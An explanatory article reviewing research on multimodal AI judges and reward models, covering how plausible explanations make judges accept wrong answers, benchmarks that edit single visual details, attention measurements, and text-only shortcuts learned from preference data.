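In the pairs that Zou and colleagues used, the two answers differ in many ways. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answer fixed and changes only the text that comes with it. Its benchmark, JUPE, has 180 main questions about medical images, charts, and images chosen because models tend to hallucinate about them. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question once, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. The judge sees one answer at a time and rates it "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". The first two ratings count as a rejection.

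Each answer appears either without an explanation or with one of several kinds. A plain explanation is an 80-to-100-word justification like one a model would ordinarily write. A chain-of-thought explanation is the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini produced along with the answer. For a third kind, GPT-5.4 mini rewrote that reasoning using 41 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority and threats.

Without explanations, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain explanation cut the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, chain-of-thought reasoning by 13.8 and deliberate persuasion by 12.5. Persuasive wording added nothing to the effect, and across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the drop.

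On the hallucination questions, plain explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers by 20.9 points, from 50.9% to 30.0%. The share of wrong answers that each judge rejected, for seven of the 14 judges, was:

| Judge | All questions, answer only | With plain explanation | Hallucination questions, answer only | With plain explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
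| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 46.9% | 21.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| Average of all 14 judges | 42.4% | 29.7% | 50.9% | 30.0% |

The hallucination questions have only 30 wrong answers, so one verdict moves a judge's score by 3.3 points. The average drop of 20.9 points is about six answers per judge. The effect is large but the sample is small, so the gap between hallucination questions and the other two kinds could shrink with more data.

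Two control conditions show that the content of the explanation matters, not just the presence of more text. A vague paragraph about "key visual elements" that supported no particular answer made the judges slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them reject 74.5% of the wrong answers, but also 54.0% of the right ones. Text that argued for the specific answer being judged made the judges more lenient. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the vague paragraph.

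The main questions are hard for these judges, which answered only 52.1% of them correctly on their own. A judge that cannot work out the answer might reasonably give some weight to a coherent argument. Cai and colleagues tested this on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, paired with deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations reduced the rate at which judges rejected these answers from 84% to 77%, about half the drop on the main questions. Uncertainty therefore probably explains a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

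### Discriminability and criterion

Explanations also made the judges less likely to reject right answers, with the average rate falling from 23.3% to 12.6%. So the judges may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these possibilities.

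The theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of how correct each answer seems. Right answers seem more correct on average than wrong ones, but the impressions of each vary along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The judge accepts every answer whose impression is above some threshold. Discriminability, *d'*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres, so a lower *c* means a more lenient judge.

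Both come from the two rejection rates:

*d'* = z(rejection rate of wrong answers) − z(rejection rate of right answers)

*c* = ½ × [z(rejection rate of wrong answers) + z(rejection rate of right answers)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, and z(30%) is about −0.52, because 30% of the curve lies below that point. The averages for the 14 judges give:

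| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | z (wrong) | z (right) | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% | −0.19 | −0.73 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| With plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.53 | −1.15 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The criterion (*c*) falls by 0.38, while discriminability (*d'*) rises by less than 0.1. The judges separate right from wrong answers about as well as before, but they accept both more readily. Cai and colleagues got nearly the same figures when they calculated the changes for each judge and averaged them, with *c* falling by 0.39 and *d'* rising by 0.04.

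The two changes nearly cancel out in overall accuracy. Out of 96 wrong and 84 right answers, the average judge rejects about 12 fewer wrong answers and accepts about 9 more right ones, so its accuracy falls from 58.3% to 56.6%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would barely notice that the judge now accepts many more wrong answers.

The result on discriminability is less firm than the result on the criterion. The 95% confidence interval for the change in *d'* runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide next to a starting value of about 0.5. The value of *d'* rose for about half of the judges and fell for the rest. On the hallucination questions alone, the same calculation from the averages shows *c* falling by 0.47 and *d'* falling from 0.86 to 0.71, but with 57 questions the decline in *d'* could easily be chance.

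A lower criterion is most harmful when a judge rates answers one at a time against a fixed standard, as when a developer discards every answer the judge marks incorrect. It can also harm best-of-N selection, because a wrong answer with a good explanation can outscore a correct answer without one.

The format of the answer also affects its rating. Cai and colleagues had six open models judge responses that merged the explanation with the answer, as vision-language models normally do. In this format, a plain explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by 22.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 14.1 when the explanation and answer were separate.

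### Two exceptions and five attempted remedies

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges whose criterion did not fall. Explanations of any kind had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best at telling right from wrong answers without them, rejecting 61.5% of the wrong ones and only 9.5% of the right ones. GPT-5.6 Luna separated right from wrong answers better when an explanation was present. Its *d'* rose by 0.50 with plain explanations and by 0.29 with the vague paragraph, so the information in the explanation cannot be the only cause.

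GPT-5.6 Luna's exception did not hold up on a separate set of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, where plain explanations reduced its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 92.5% to 90.8%, but that is a difference of only two answers. The 12 judges tested on this set lost 15.5 points on average, and drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the average by another 7.2 points. The box appeared whether or not the object was the right one, so it misled the judges much as the text did.

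Cai and colleagues then tried adding one sentence to the instructions for ten judges that had received persuasive explanations. The averages were:

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| (No explanation shown) | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
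| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Warnings about bias or persuasion did almost nothing. The instruction to be conservative worked best on average, but it mainly moved the threshold back, undoing about a third of the fall in *c* and leaving *d'* almost unchanged. Its effect also varied widely between models. Gemma 3-12B went from rejecting 25.8% of wrong answers to 48.5%, but its rejection of right answers also rose, from 9.8% to 24.8%. InternVL3.5-8B became slightly worse at catching wrong answers.

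Telling the judge to work out its own answer first is similar to Zou and colleagues' use of a reference answer, but it had little chance to work here because the judge was still told to output only the letter of its verdict and so could not write its answer down. Cai and colleagues also ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings. Their results therefore do not rule out that a method such as BIRCH, or simply more reasoning, would protect a strong model. Writing out reasoning before the verdict did not help the six open models. It raised their average rating of wrong answers even when there was no explanation.

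JUPE also includes an image-removal test, which shows more clearly than the image reliance score that judges get some information from the image. Eleven judges rated the same answers with a blank image. Without explanations, they rejected 59.9% of the wrong answers and 54.3% of the right ones, which is close to rejecting at random. With the real image, they rejected 42.6% of the wrong answers and 25.9% of the right ones. Calculated from these averages, *d'* is 0.14 with the blank image and 0.46 with the real one.

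Even when judges were given a blank image, adding a plain explanation to wrong answers reduced the rejection rate from 59.9% to 37.1%. The explanation made the judges more likely to accept claims they had no image to check.

### What attention to the image can show

When Zou and colleagues write that judges pay little attention to the image, they mean that removing it changes accuracy very little. "Attention" also has a technical meaning. In each layer of a language model, every token gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) defines a token's visual attention ratio as the sum of its weights on the image tokens, averaged over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the calculation. The ratio is typically high in the first few layers and then falls steeply.

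*MJ1* (2026) applies this idea to judges. It argues that a judge gives the image less attention as the text of its judgment grows, so the judge should record what it sees at the start. The MJ1 judge lists its observations of each image, extracts the claims from each answer, checks the claims against the observations, and only then scores. Like BIRCH, it turns the image into text before the comparison. But the argument about attention relies on other researchers' measurements of models answering questions, not of judges.

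Direct measurements on judges are rare. Vu and colleagues trained a judge to compare images and found that its attention changed little when the criterion changed, which agrees with their finding that the judges' verdicts hardly depended on the criterion. Their result doesn't show how a judge of written answers distributes its attention while it checks a description against a photograph.

Such a measurement would also be hard to interpret, partly because the result depends on whether attention is counted per token or in total. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports attention in LLaVA-1.6-7B, which splits an image into far more tokens than the Qwen models do. Per token, text gets much more attention than the image. In total, the image gets more than the text in the early layers because it has so many tokens, but the text gets more in later layers. Two models that use an image equally well could therefore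 have quite different attention ratios.

Low attention to the image in the later layers doesn't prove that the model ignored it either. FastV, an earlier method that *MJ1* cites, discards half of the image tokens after the second layer with almost no loss of performance. Perhaps the model never needed those tokens, or perhaps the first two layers had already copied the useful information into the text tokens. Attention weights alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

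High attention to an image does not prove that a model uses it correctly. In one case from *The Cost of Language* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to pick the real photograph out of four images. Replacing the text after the images raised the share of attention on them in one layer from 3.63% to 11.09%, but the model gave the same wrong answer.

Training experiments on models that answer questions give mixed results. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), rewarding a model for paying more attention to image tokens overall brought little or no gain and lowered performance on some tasks. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports better reasoning from rewarding attention to the relevant regions of the image. The difference suggests that attending to the right regions matters more than the total amount of attention. *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) reports that forcing a model to attend to images lowers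 its performance when the images add nothing to the text. The same may be true of judges on the many preference pairs that can be decided from the text, where paying little attention to the image would be efficient rather than a fault.

Changing the image and watching the output gives stronger evidence than attention weights, because it tests cause and effect. *Faithful-MR1* (2026), another paper on answering questions, masks the relevant regions of a picture and identifies the words in the model's response whose probabilities change. A similar test for a judge would cover the train's cars and check whether the gap between the judge's scores for the four-car and six-car answers disappears. If the gap stayed the same, the judge's preference could not have come from counting the cars, however much attention it had paid to them.

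## Judging answers that differ in one visual detail

Covering part of the image is one way to find out whether a verdict depends on it. Another is to leave the image alone and change a single visual fact in the answer. With the train photograph, the procedure would be:

1. Take the answer that gives the train four red cars and confirm that it is correct.
2. Change "four" to "six" wherever the number appears, and leave every other word as it was.
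3. Have the judge score the two versions separately, or compare them side by side.
4. Check whether the six-car version gets a lower score or loses the comparison.

The two answers in a natural preference pair differ in length, style and detail as well as accuracy, and any of these can decide which one a reward model prefers. Creating the second answer by changing one visual detail in the first removes nearly all the other differences, so informativeness bias has little effect. The label is also easier to verify, because a person has only one fact to check against the image.

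The method works only if the text alone doesn't reveal the edit. The altered family-tree solution in M-JudgeBench contradicted itself, so the error was detectable without the image. Inserted errors can also share recognisable wording, a known weakness of those in POVID.

### The FOCUS benchmark

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind, FOCUS, in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. Of its 4,089 instances, 2,363 are for testing judges of image generators, and in these the edit changes the generated picture. The other 1,726 are answers to questions about a picture.

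To create these answers, the team took 600 image-question pairs from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each question, and people reviewed the answers. The same model then rewrote the answers, inserting one specified kind of error each time. Annotators saw the word-level differences between the two versions and rejected edits that were nonsensical or too obvious. They also found 473 harmless edits, such as paraphrases, which the team kept as a control because a good judge should rate both versions alike. Harmless edits make up more than a quarter of the 1,726 edits, which suggests that a model told to insert errors often fails to do so.

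That leaves 1,253 answers with a real error. Five of the 18 kinds match the hallucinations described at the start:

| Kind of edit | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swapped | 105 | Strawberries on a table become raspberries |
| Attribute changed | 91 | Rainbow sprinkles on cupcakes become chocolate sprinkles |
| Spatial relation changed | 90 | A cardboard tiger in front of cereal boxes moves behind them |
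| Object or detail invented | 83 | A pedestrian in the rain gains a bright red shopping bag |
| Number changed | 86 | Three dogs become five |

The edits are careful. In the fruit example, the edit replaces both mentions of strawberries, so the answer stays consistent and a model can detect the error only by checking the photograph. However, many of the other kinds of edit do not introduce hallucinations. One replaces "orange tabby cat" with "feline", which is vaguer but true, and another gives a poem the wrong mood. FOCUS's overall miss rates therefore cover errors in general, not only hallucinations.

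### Miss rates by judging method

Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. What counts as a miss depends on the method:

- **One answer alone.** The judge gives the edited answer the same score as the original.
- **Side by side.** The judge fails to pick the original as the better answer. A tie is a miss, and each pair runs in both orders.
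- **With a reference.** The judge sees the original as a model answer and still gives the edited version full marks.

These are the miss rates on the 1,253 answers. "Separate criteria" means the judge rates qualities such as trustworthiness and completeness one by one. "Rubric" means the instructions describe what each score stands for.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
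|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, plain instructions | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| One answer, rubric | 36.6% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| One answer, separate criteria | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| With a reference | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |
| Side by side, plain instructions | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Side by side, separate criteria | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |

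Side-by-side comparison is the most reliable method for every judge except LLaVA-Critic, a much weaker model that showed the opposite pattern on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

Judges of generated pictures did worse. With plain instructions, they missed 46% to 55% of the errors when they scored a single picture and missed 32% to 36% when they compared two.

A judge given the correct answer as a reference can find the altered word by comparing the two texts, without looking at the picture, so the reference results are weaker evidence of visual ability than they seem. Even so, the four judges gave full marks to between 15% and 22% of the edited answers. When the researchers reworded the reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen3.5's from 21.8% to 23.1%, so part of the benefit of providing a reference came from matching wording.

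Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in side-by-side judging may partly reflect the choice of pictures. The model wrote the original answers, and people kept the ones they found acceptable, so the test consists mostly of pictures it had described well.

The lowest side-by-side miss rates on FOCUS were 12% to 16%, while the strongest judges on M-JudgeBench caught nearly all altered visual details. The tasks differ in difficulty because FOCUS annotators discarded obvious edits and many FOCUS errors concern tone, causes or omissions.

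### What the harmless edits reveal

The control edits make the single-answer figures harder to trust. The table gives the share of answers whose score stayed the same after an edit. A good judge's share would be low for edits that introduce errors and high for harmless edits.

| Judge, scoring one answer | Plain: errors | Plain: harmless | Separate criteria: errors | Separate criteria: harmless |
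|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 43.4% | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 47.8% | 28.2% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 43.1% | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 42.5% |

GPT-5.4 changed its score after 55.9% of the real errors and 52.2% of the harmless edits. Much of what counts as detection may therefore be ordinary variation between scorings. If so, judges that see one answer at a time overlook more errors than the miss rates indicate. However, the measure records only whether a score changed, not whether it rose or fell, and real errors probably lowered the score more consistently than harmless edits did.

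The same table casts doubt on the benefit of separate criteria. Using them cut Claude Opus 4.6's miss rate from 41.6% to 24.6%, but also made its scores less stable after harmless edits, by almost exactly as much. Khan and colleagues' counting method would produce this effect by itself. With several criteria, an edit counts as a miss only if every relevant score stays the same, so each extra score adds another chance of a change.

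Side-by-side judges were allowed to call a tie, but with plain instructions they declared a winner in at least 82% of the pairs whose two versions were equally good. The published measure does not show which version won. If it was mostly the original, the judges preferred the original nearly as often when the edit was harmless as when it was an error, and the side-by-side miss rates would partly reflect a preference for the original's wording. If the winners were mixed, the judges were only reluctant to call a tie, which is a smaller problem.

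### Which errors judges miss

Khan and colleagues compare four broad categories of edits, averaged over the four judges and the different instructions, and do not publish a miss rate for each kind of edit. In single-answer scoring, judges most often missed errors in what the picture plainly shows (swapped entities, changed attributes, altered positions, invented objects) and errors of meaning, such as replacing a kimono with a sari. They did much better on both when comparing the answers side by side.

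This agrees with VLRMBench, where judges caught visual errors less often than ordinary ones. The paper's abstract lists spatial errors and hallucinated content as particular weaknesses, but the category averages can't show whether invented objects are harder to catch than misplaced ones. With 83 to 105 instances of each kind, small differences between kinds would also be within the margin of error.

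### More reasoning, and errors without a penalty

Khan and colleagues also reran the most structured single-answer and side-by-side instructions at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning helped judges that scored one answer about a picture, but it generally hurt judges that compared two answers, which did best at the low or medium setting. With generated pictures, single-answer judges did best at the medium setting. The commercial models' full reasoning is hidden, so the researchers could only speculate about the causes. A judge that compares two nearly identical answers needs to check one detail, and longer reasoning may lead it to prefer the wrong answer for an unimportant reason.

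Judges sometimes mention an error in their written explanations without penalising it. A judge might note that the photograph shows four cars, not six, and still give the answer the same score as the correct version. Khan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the Gemini judge's explanations mentioned any mistake. Counting those mentions as detections lowered the miss rate only slightly, though the effect was larger for judges that scored one answer than for judges that compared two. Because the check counted any mistake, not only the inserted one, it may overstate how often the judge identified the inserted error without penalising it.

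In most of the missed cases, the judge's explanation doesn't mention the error, so reading the explanations would catch few of these errors.

### Misreading the picture and misusing what was read

A judge can fail to penalise the six-car answer because it miscounts the cars. It can also count four cars when asked and still rate the six-car answer as highly as the correct one. Park and colleagues measured how often each happens.

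They edited correct answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge so that only a visual fact was wrong. They counted an error whenever the judge scored the edited answer as high as the correct one or higher. For each misranked pair, they checked whether the same model could answer a direct question about the picture. If it could not, they attributed the error to poor perception. If it could, they concluded that the judge had relied on the answer's description of the picture instead of its own.

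| Judge | Correct ranking | Wrong, and the model also answers the visual question wrongly | Wrong, though the model answers the visual question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Flex-Judge-VL-7B is an open judge that learned to evaluate from text-only examples. Both models answered the visual question correctly in most of the cases they misjudged. If that question is a fair measure of the judge's visual perception, better perception alone would not have prevented those errors.

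One published example shows a judge copying the counts in the answer it is grading. The question asks which of two flasks has the higher concentration of green particles, and GPT-4's answer counts nine in the first and seven in the second. An untrained judge starts to count but repeats GPT-4's numbers and gives the answer full marks. A judge trained by Park and colleagues counts ten particles in the second flask and concludes that the answer is wrong. Human raters had given the answer 1 out of 5.

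The researchers also made answers with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. The untrained judges distinguished these from the correct answer more than 80% of the time, but did over 10 points worse when only the visual fact was wrong. A judge can detect faulty reasoning from the text alone, so a high score on answers with several faults is weak evidence that it checks the answer against the image.

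### The visual question as a stand-in for what the judge saw

The visual question is an imperfect way to separate the two failures. A question such as "how many cars does the train have?" directs the model to the cars, but nothing does so when it judges a long description, and it may never check them. A correct answer to the question therefore shows that the model can detect the detail, but not that it did so while judging. The 16.4% includes both cases where the judge detected a conflict and ignored it and cases where it never compared that part of the answer with the picture. Fixing the first problem requires a judge that gives more weight to accuracy, while fixing the second requires one that checks each claim.

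Lucky guesses also cause some perception failures to be counted as misuse. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B guessed the right reply a quarter of the time when it could not make out a detail, the 14.0% would be only three quarters of its real perception failures. The true split would then be about 18.7% poor perception and 11.7% misuse, making poor perception, rather than misuse, the more common error.

Park and colleagues also don't report how often the models answered the visual question wrongly on pairs they ranked correctly. If that happened often, the models must have ranked many pairs correctly for reasons other than the picture.

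The opposite mistake is to conclude too quickly that a judge ignores the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) argues that a judge may fail to react to a changed detail because it cannot perceive the change, and cites a report in which frontier models missed an edit even with both versions side by side. A test that changes one detail should therefore also check whether the judge can see that detail, which the visual question does despite its faults.

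### Training a judge on ordered errors

To reduce both failures, Park and colleagues built a training set of about 3,000 examples, which they call the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset. They made it in four steps:

1. They took preferred answers from MMPR, a public collection of preference pairs, and kept only those whose final result matched the known correct one.
2. A strong model such as GPT-5 listed three to six visible details that mattered for the question and did not appear in its wording.
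3. The model rewrote the correct answer twice. One version changes visual details but keeps the logic, and the other changes visual details and also adds a reasoning error.
4. A filter discarded any rewrite that still reached the correct final result.

The method relies on a finding from earlier work that models are better at writing a subtle visual error on request than at detecting one.

Each example has a known order, with the correct answer first, the visually wrong answer second, and the answer with both faults last. The judge scores all three, and reinforcement learning with GRPO rewards it according to how close its ranking comes:

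reward = format × (1 − number of pairs in the wrong order ÷ 3)

The format score is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is how many cars the train has. One answer says four, another says six, and the last says six and adds that this makes two groups of two. A judge receives 1 if it ranks the answers in that order and 0 if it reverses the order.

A judge gets two thirds of a point for either of two mistakes. It can rank the correct four-car answer first but put the two wrong answers in the wrong order, which would do no harm in Best-of-N selection. Or it can rank the plain six-car answer first, which is the failure the training aims to remove. A reward that gave more weight to ranking the correct answer first would score these mistakes differently.

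Training Flex-Judge-VL-7B in this way raised its accuracy on pairs with only a visual error from 76.6% to 85.7%. Cases where it misjudged the pair and also answered the visual question wrongly fell from 9.4% to 6.7% of pairs. Cases where it misjudged the pair but answered the question correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, a larger drop in both absolute and relative terms. This is what we would expect if ranking practice improves a model's use of visual information more than its perception. The trained judge still failed on fine or ambiguous details and on pictures where the answer depends on three-dimensional structure.

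### Do the gains carry over to natural hallucinations?

The 85.7% comes from answers that the researchers had edited in much the same way as the training answers. MLLM-as-a-Judge also has natural answers with human preferences, and the gains on those are much smaller. Leaving out ties, the trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B agreed with people on 64.5% of pairs, up from 62.3%, a gain of 2.2 points compared with 9.1 on the edited pairs. A 32-billion-parameter version rose from 69.4% to 70.9%, and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a second base model, rose from 66.3% to 69.1%.

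The paper also reports that the trained judge matches GPT-4o when scoring single answers, with a correlation with human scores of 0.466 against GPT-4o's 0.439. However, the two averages seem to be calculated differently. GPT-4o's figure is the plain mean of its correlations on the benchmark's 14 tasks. The trained judge's plain mean is only 0.350, up from 0.303 before training but still well below GPT-4o's.

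Inserted errors account for only part of the improvement on natural answers. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B on 10,000 ordinary preference pairs from MMPR, and on the same number of examples with inserted errors. The table shows the model's agreement with people on natural pairs without ties, for all 14 tasks and for captions of photographs from COCO, a standard image collection.

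| Training | All tasks | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| Inserted errors, as pairs | 64.4% | 70.8% |
| Inserted errors, as rankings of three | 64.8% | 72.2% |

Training on ordinary pairs accounts for 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained over all tasks, and inserted errors with the ranking reward add the other 0.7. On captions, which mostly describe what is visible, the inserted errors and ranking reward add 2.4 points, which is some sign that the training helps where visual accuracy matters most. But the human preferences in this benchmark reflect overall quality, and the researchers did not test the judge specifically on pairs that differ in hallucination. The many pairs in which neither answer invents anything could dilute a real gain on hallucinated answers.

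The way the training set was built suggests that training on it will carry over only partly to judging open descriptions. The filter removed visually wrong answers that still reached the right final result, so a judge can do well by solving the problem and comparing results, as it could with the multiple-choice questions in MMMU-Pro. In an open description, a hallucinated detail often doesn't affect any conclusion. For example, POVID's rejected caption adds fishing poles to a boat, and nothing else in the description depends on them.

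Natural hallucinations may also be harder for a judge to detect than inserted ones. A model that writes "fork" because forks usually lie beside knives makes a mistake that other models trained on similar text tend to accept. VL-RewardBench's filter selected for such shared mistakes. To insert an error, an editor model that has the picture and the correct answer changes a colour or a number on request, and the result may not be an error a vision-language model would make by itself.

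## Text-only shortcuts learned from preference data

A reward model trained on edited answers can learn to recognise traces of the editing in the wording instead of the error. These traces are one kind of text-only shortcut, a pattern that predicts the chosen answer without the image. Li, Wen and colleagues measured how much reward models depend on these shortcuts and how their accuracy changes on data where the patterns no longer hold.

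### Three training sets, nine tests

They turned InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, into a reward model with a scalar head and trained one copy on each of three datasets: VLFeedback (answers that GPT-4V rated), POVID (errors that GPT-4V inserted) and RLHF-V (errors that people corrected). They then tested each copy on held-out pairs from all three datasets, with no image shared between training and test data.

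| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averages 91.4% when the training and test pairs come from the same dataset and 68.1% in the six out-of-distribution tests. The VLFeedback model did slightly better on POVID's test pairs than on its own. The POVID model ranked every pair in its own test set correctly but scored 47.8% on RLHF-V's 400 test pairs, which is within the margin of error of guessing, even though both datasets are supposed to teach a model to prefer answers without hallucinations.

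The amount of training data does not explain the differences. VLFeedback has 79,258 training instructions, POVID 16,336 and RLHF-V 5,265. Cutting VLFeedback to 3,000 instructions lowered its average on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%, still far above POVID's 53.9% and RLHF-V's 71.3%. Each VLFeedback instruction has four answers and can supply up to six pairs, so the smaller set could still supply up to 18,000 pairs.

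### Training and testing without the image

To find out what the models had learned, Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images from the training data, the test data or both. The table gives accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image | With image | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
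| Without | Without | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| Without | With image | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| With image | Without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

A model trained and tested without images ranked 99.5% of POVID's pairs correctly. Testing reward models only on held-out pairs from their own training datasets would show almost no difference between a model that uses the image and one that can't see it. Removing images did have a small effect, and the largest drop in accuracy, 4.6 points, came when the model trained on VLFeedback with images was tested without them.

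Not everything a model learns from text is a shortcut. VLFeedback's labels also reflect helpfulness and ethical soundness, which a reader can often judge without the picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who built BaseReward, report that text-only preference data helps multimodal reward models. A pattern is a shortcut if it fails on other data, and the text-only models did fail when Li, Wen and colleagues tested them on the two datasets they had not trained on.

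### How POVID gives away the answer

POVID creates rejected answers by inserting errors into correct ones, often along with descriptive phrases unrelated to the question. For example, if the question is how many cars a train has, the chosen answer might say four, while the rejected one says six and adds that a man in a blue cap is waving from the platform. A reward model can rank this pair correctly by penalizing any unrequested description, and if most rejected answers have one, that rule is usually right. The rule doesn't help on RLHF-V, where both answers are full descriptions that differ in a few corrected segments.

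In a small stress test, both answers in a simulated example were slightly reworded, and neither the ordinary model nor the text-only model gave the correct answer the higher score. This is a single constructed case, so the evidence for the shortcut comes mainly from the 99.5% and 47.8% figures.

Answer length also helps predict the label, but it cannot account for these scores. Always picking the shorter answer would be right on at most 68.5% of POVID's training pairs. In VLFeedback, the chosen answer is longer in 59.8% of pairs, but the text-only model scored 85.4%. Li, Wen and colleagues also removed pairs from each test set until the chosen answer was longer as often as shorter. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so they must have been using subtler patterns than length.

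The researchers suspect that models with access to the picture still rely on the wording because it is easier to learn from. A picture holds many fine details, few of which bear on any one answer. They tested this by letting the model cut each image into more sub-images, which makes small details easier to read. Accuracy on unfamiliar data improved for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but not for the one trained on VLFeedback, and going from 6 sub-images to 12 barely reduced the dependence on shortcuts. Larger models did better overall, but versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

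### Shortcut-failure degradation

A low score on unfamiliar data could have other causes, such as new topics or a different labelling policy. To isolate the part that comes from text, Li, Wen and colleagues define a measure called shortcut-failure degradation (SFD). They train a text-only model on the same data as the ordinary reward model and use it to divide an unfamiliar test set into the pairs it ranks correctly and the pairs it ranks wrongly. Then they compare how the ordinary model, which sees the image, does on each group:

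SFD = accuracy on pairs the text-only model ranks correctly − accuracy on pairs the text-only model ranks wrongly

If the ordinary model ranked 85% of the first group and 45.5% of the second correctly, its SFD would be 39.5 points. The measured SFD also averaged 39.5 points across the six combinations, ranging from 14.2 to 57.5.

An SFD of zero would mean that the text-only model's mistakes don't help predict the ordinary model's. Some overlap is normal even without shortcuts, because both models start from the same parameters and both will get mislabelled and unusually difficult pairs wrong. An SFD of 14 might therefore be little evidence of shortcuts. An SFD above 50 is hard to explain unless the ordinary model is ranking most pairs by their wording.

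### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Some training pairs can't be settled from the text, and these are the ones that should teach a model to look. The remedy in *The Devil Is in the Details* finds them automatically:

1. Start two identical reward models. The main one receives the image, the question and the answers. The other receives only the question and the answers.
2. For each training pair, compute the Bradley-Terry loss of both models, L for the main model and L_text for the text-only one.
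3. Multiply the main model's loss on that pair by a weight, which the researchers call the shortcut-failure coefficient:

   weight = L_text ÷ (L + L_text)

4. After training, discard the text-only model. The main model then works like any other scalar-head reward model, at no extra cost per answer.

For example, the main model might have a loss of 0.2 on each of two pairs, which means it gives the correct ranking a probability of about 82% in both cases.

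| Pair | L | L_text | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording gives no help | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Wording gives the answer away | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The text-only model gives the correct ranking of the first pair a probability of about 45%, which is close to guessing. This pair could be the four-car and six-car descriptions, if they differ only in the number of cars. In the second pair, a telltale phrase raises the probability to about 95%. The first pair counts four times as much as the second.

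The weighted loss is L × L_text ÷ (L + L_text), which can never be larger than L_text. If the text-only model has a low loss on a pair, that pair therefore has almost no influence, however badly the main model does on it. This is intended when the text signal is a shortcut, but it also discards real text signals. The weighting also handles mislabelled pairs poorly. Both models do badly on them, so they get a weight of about 0.5, more than correctly labelled pairs whose wording reveals the preferred response.

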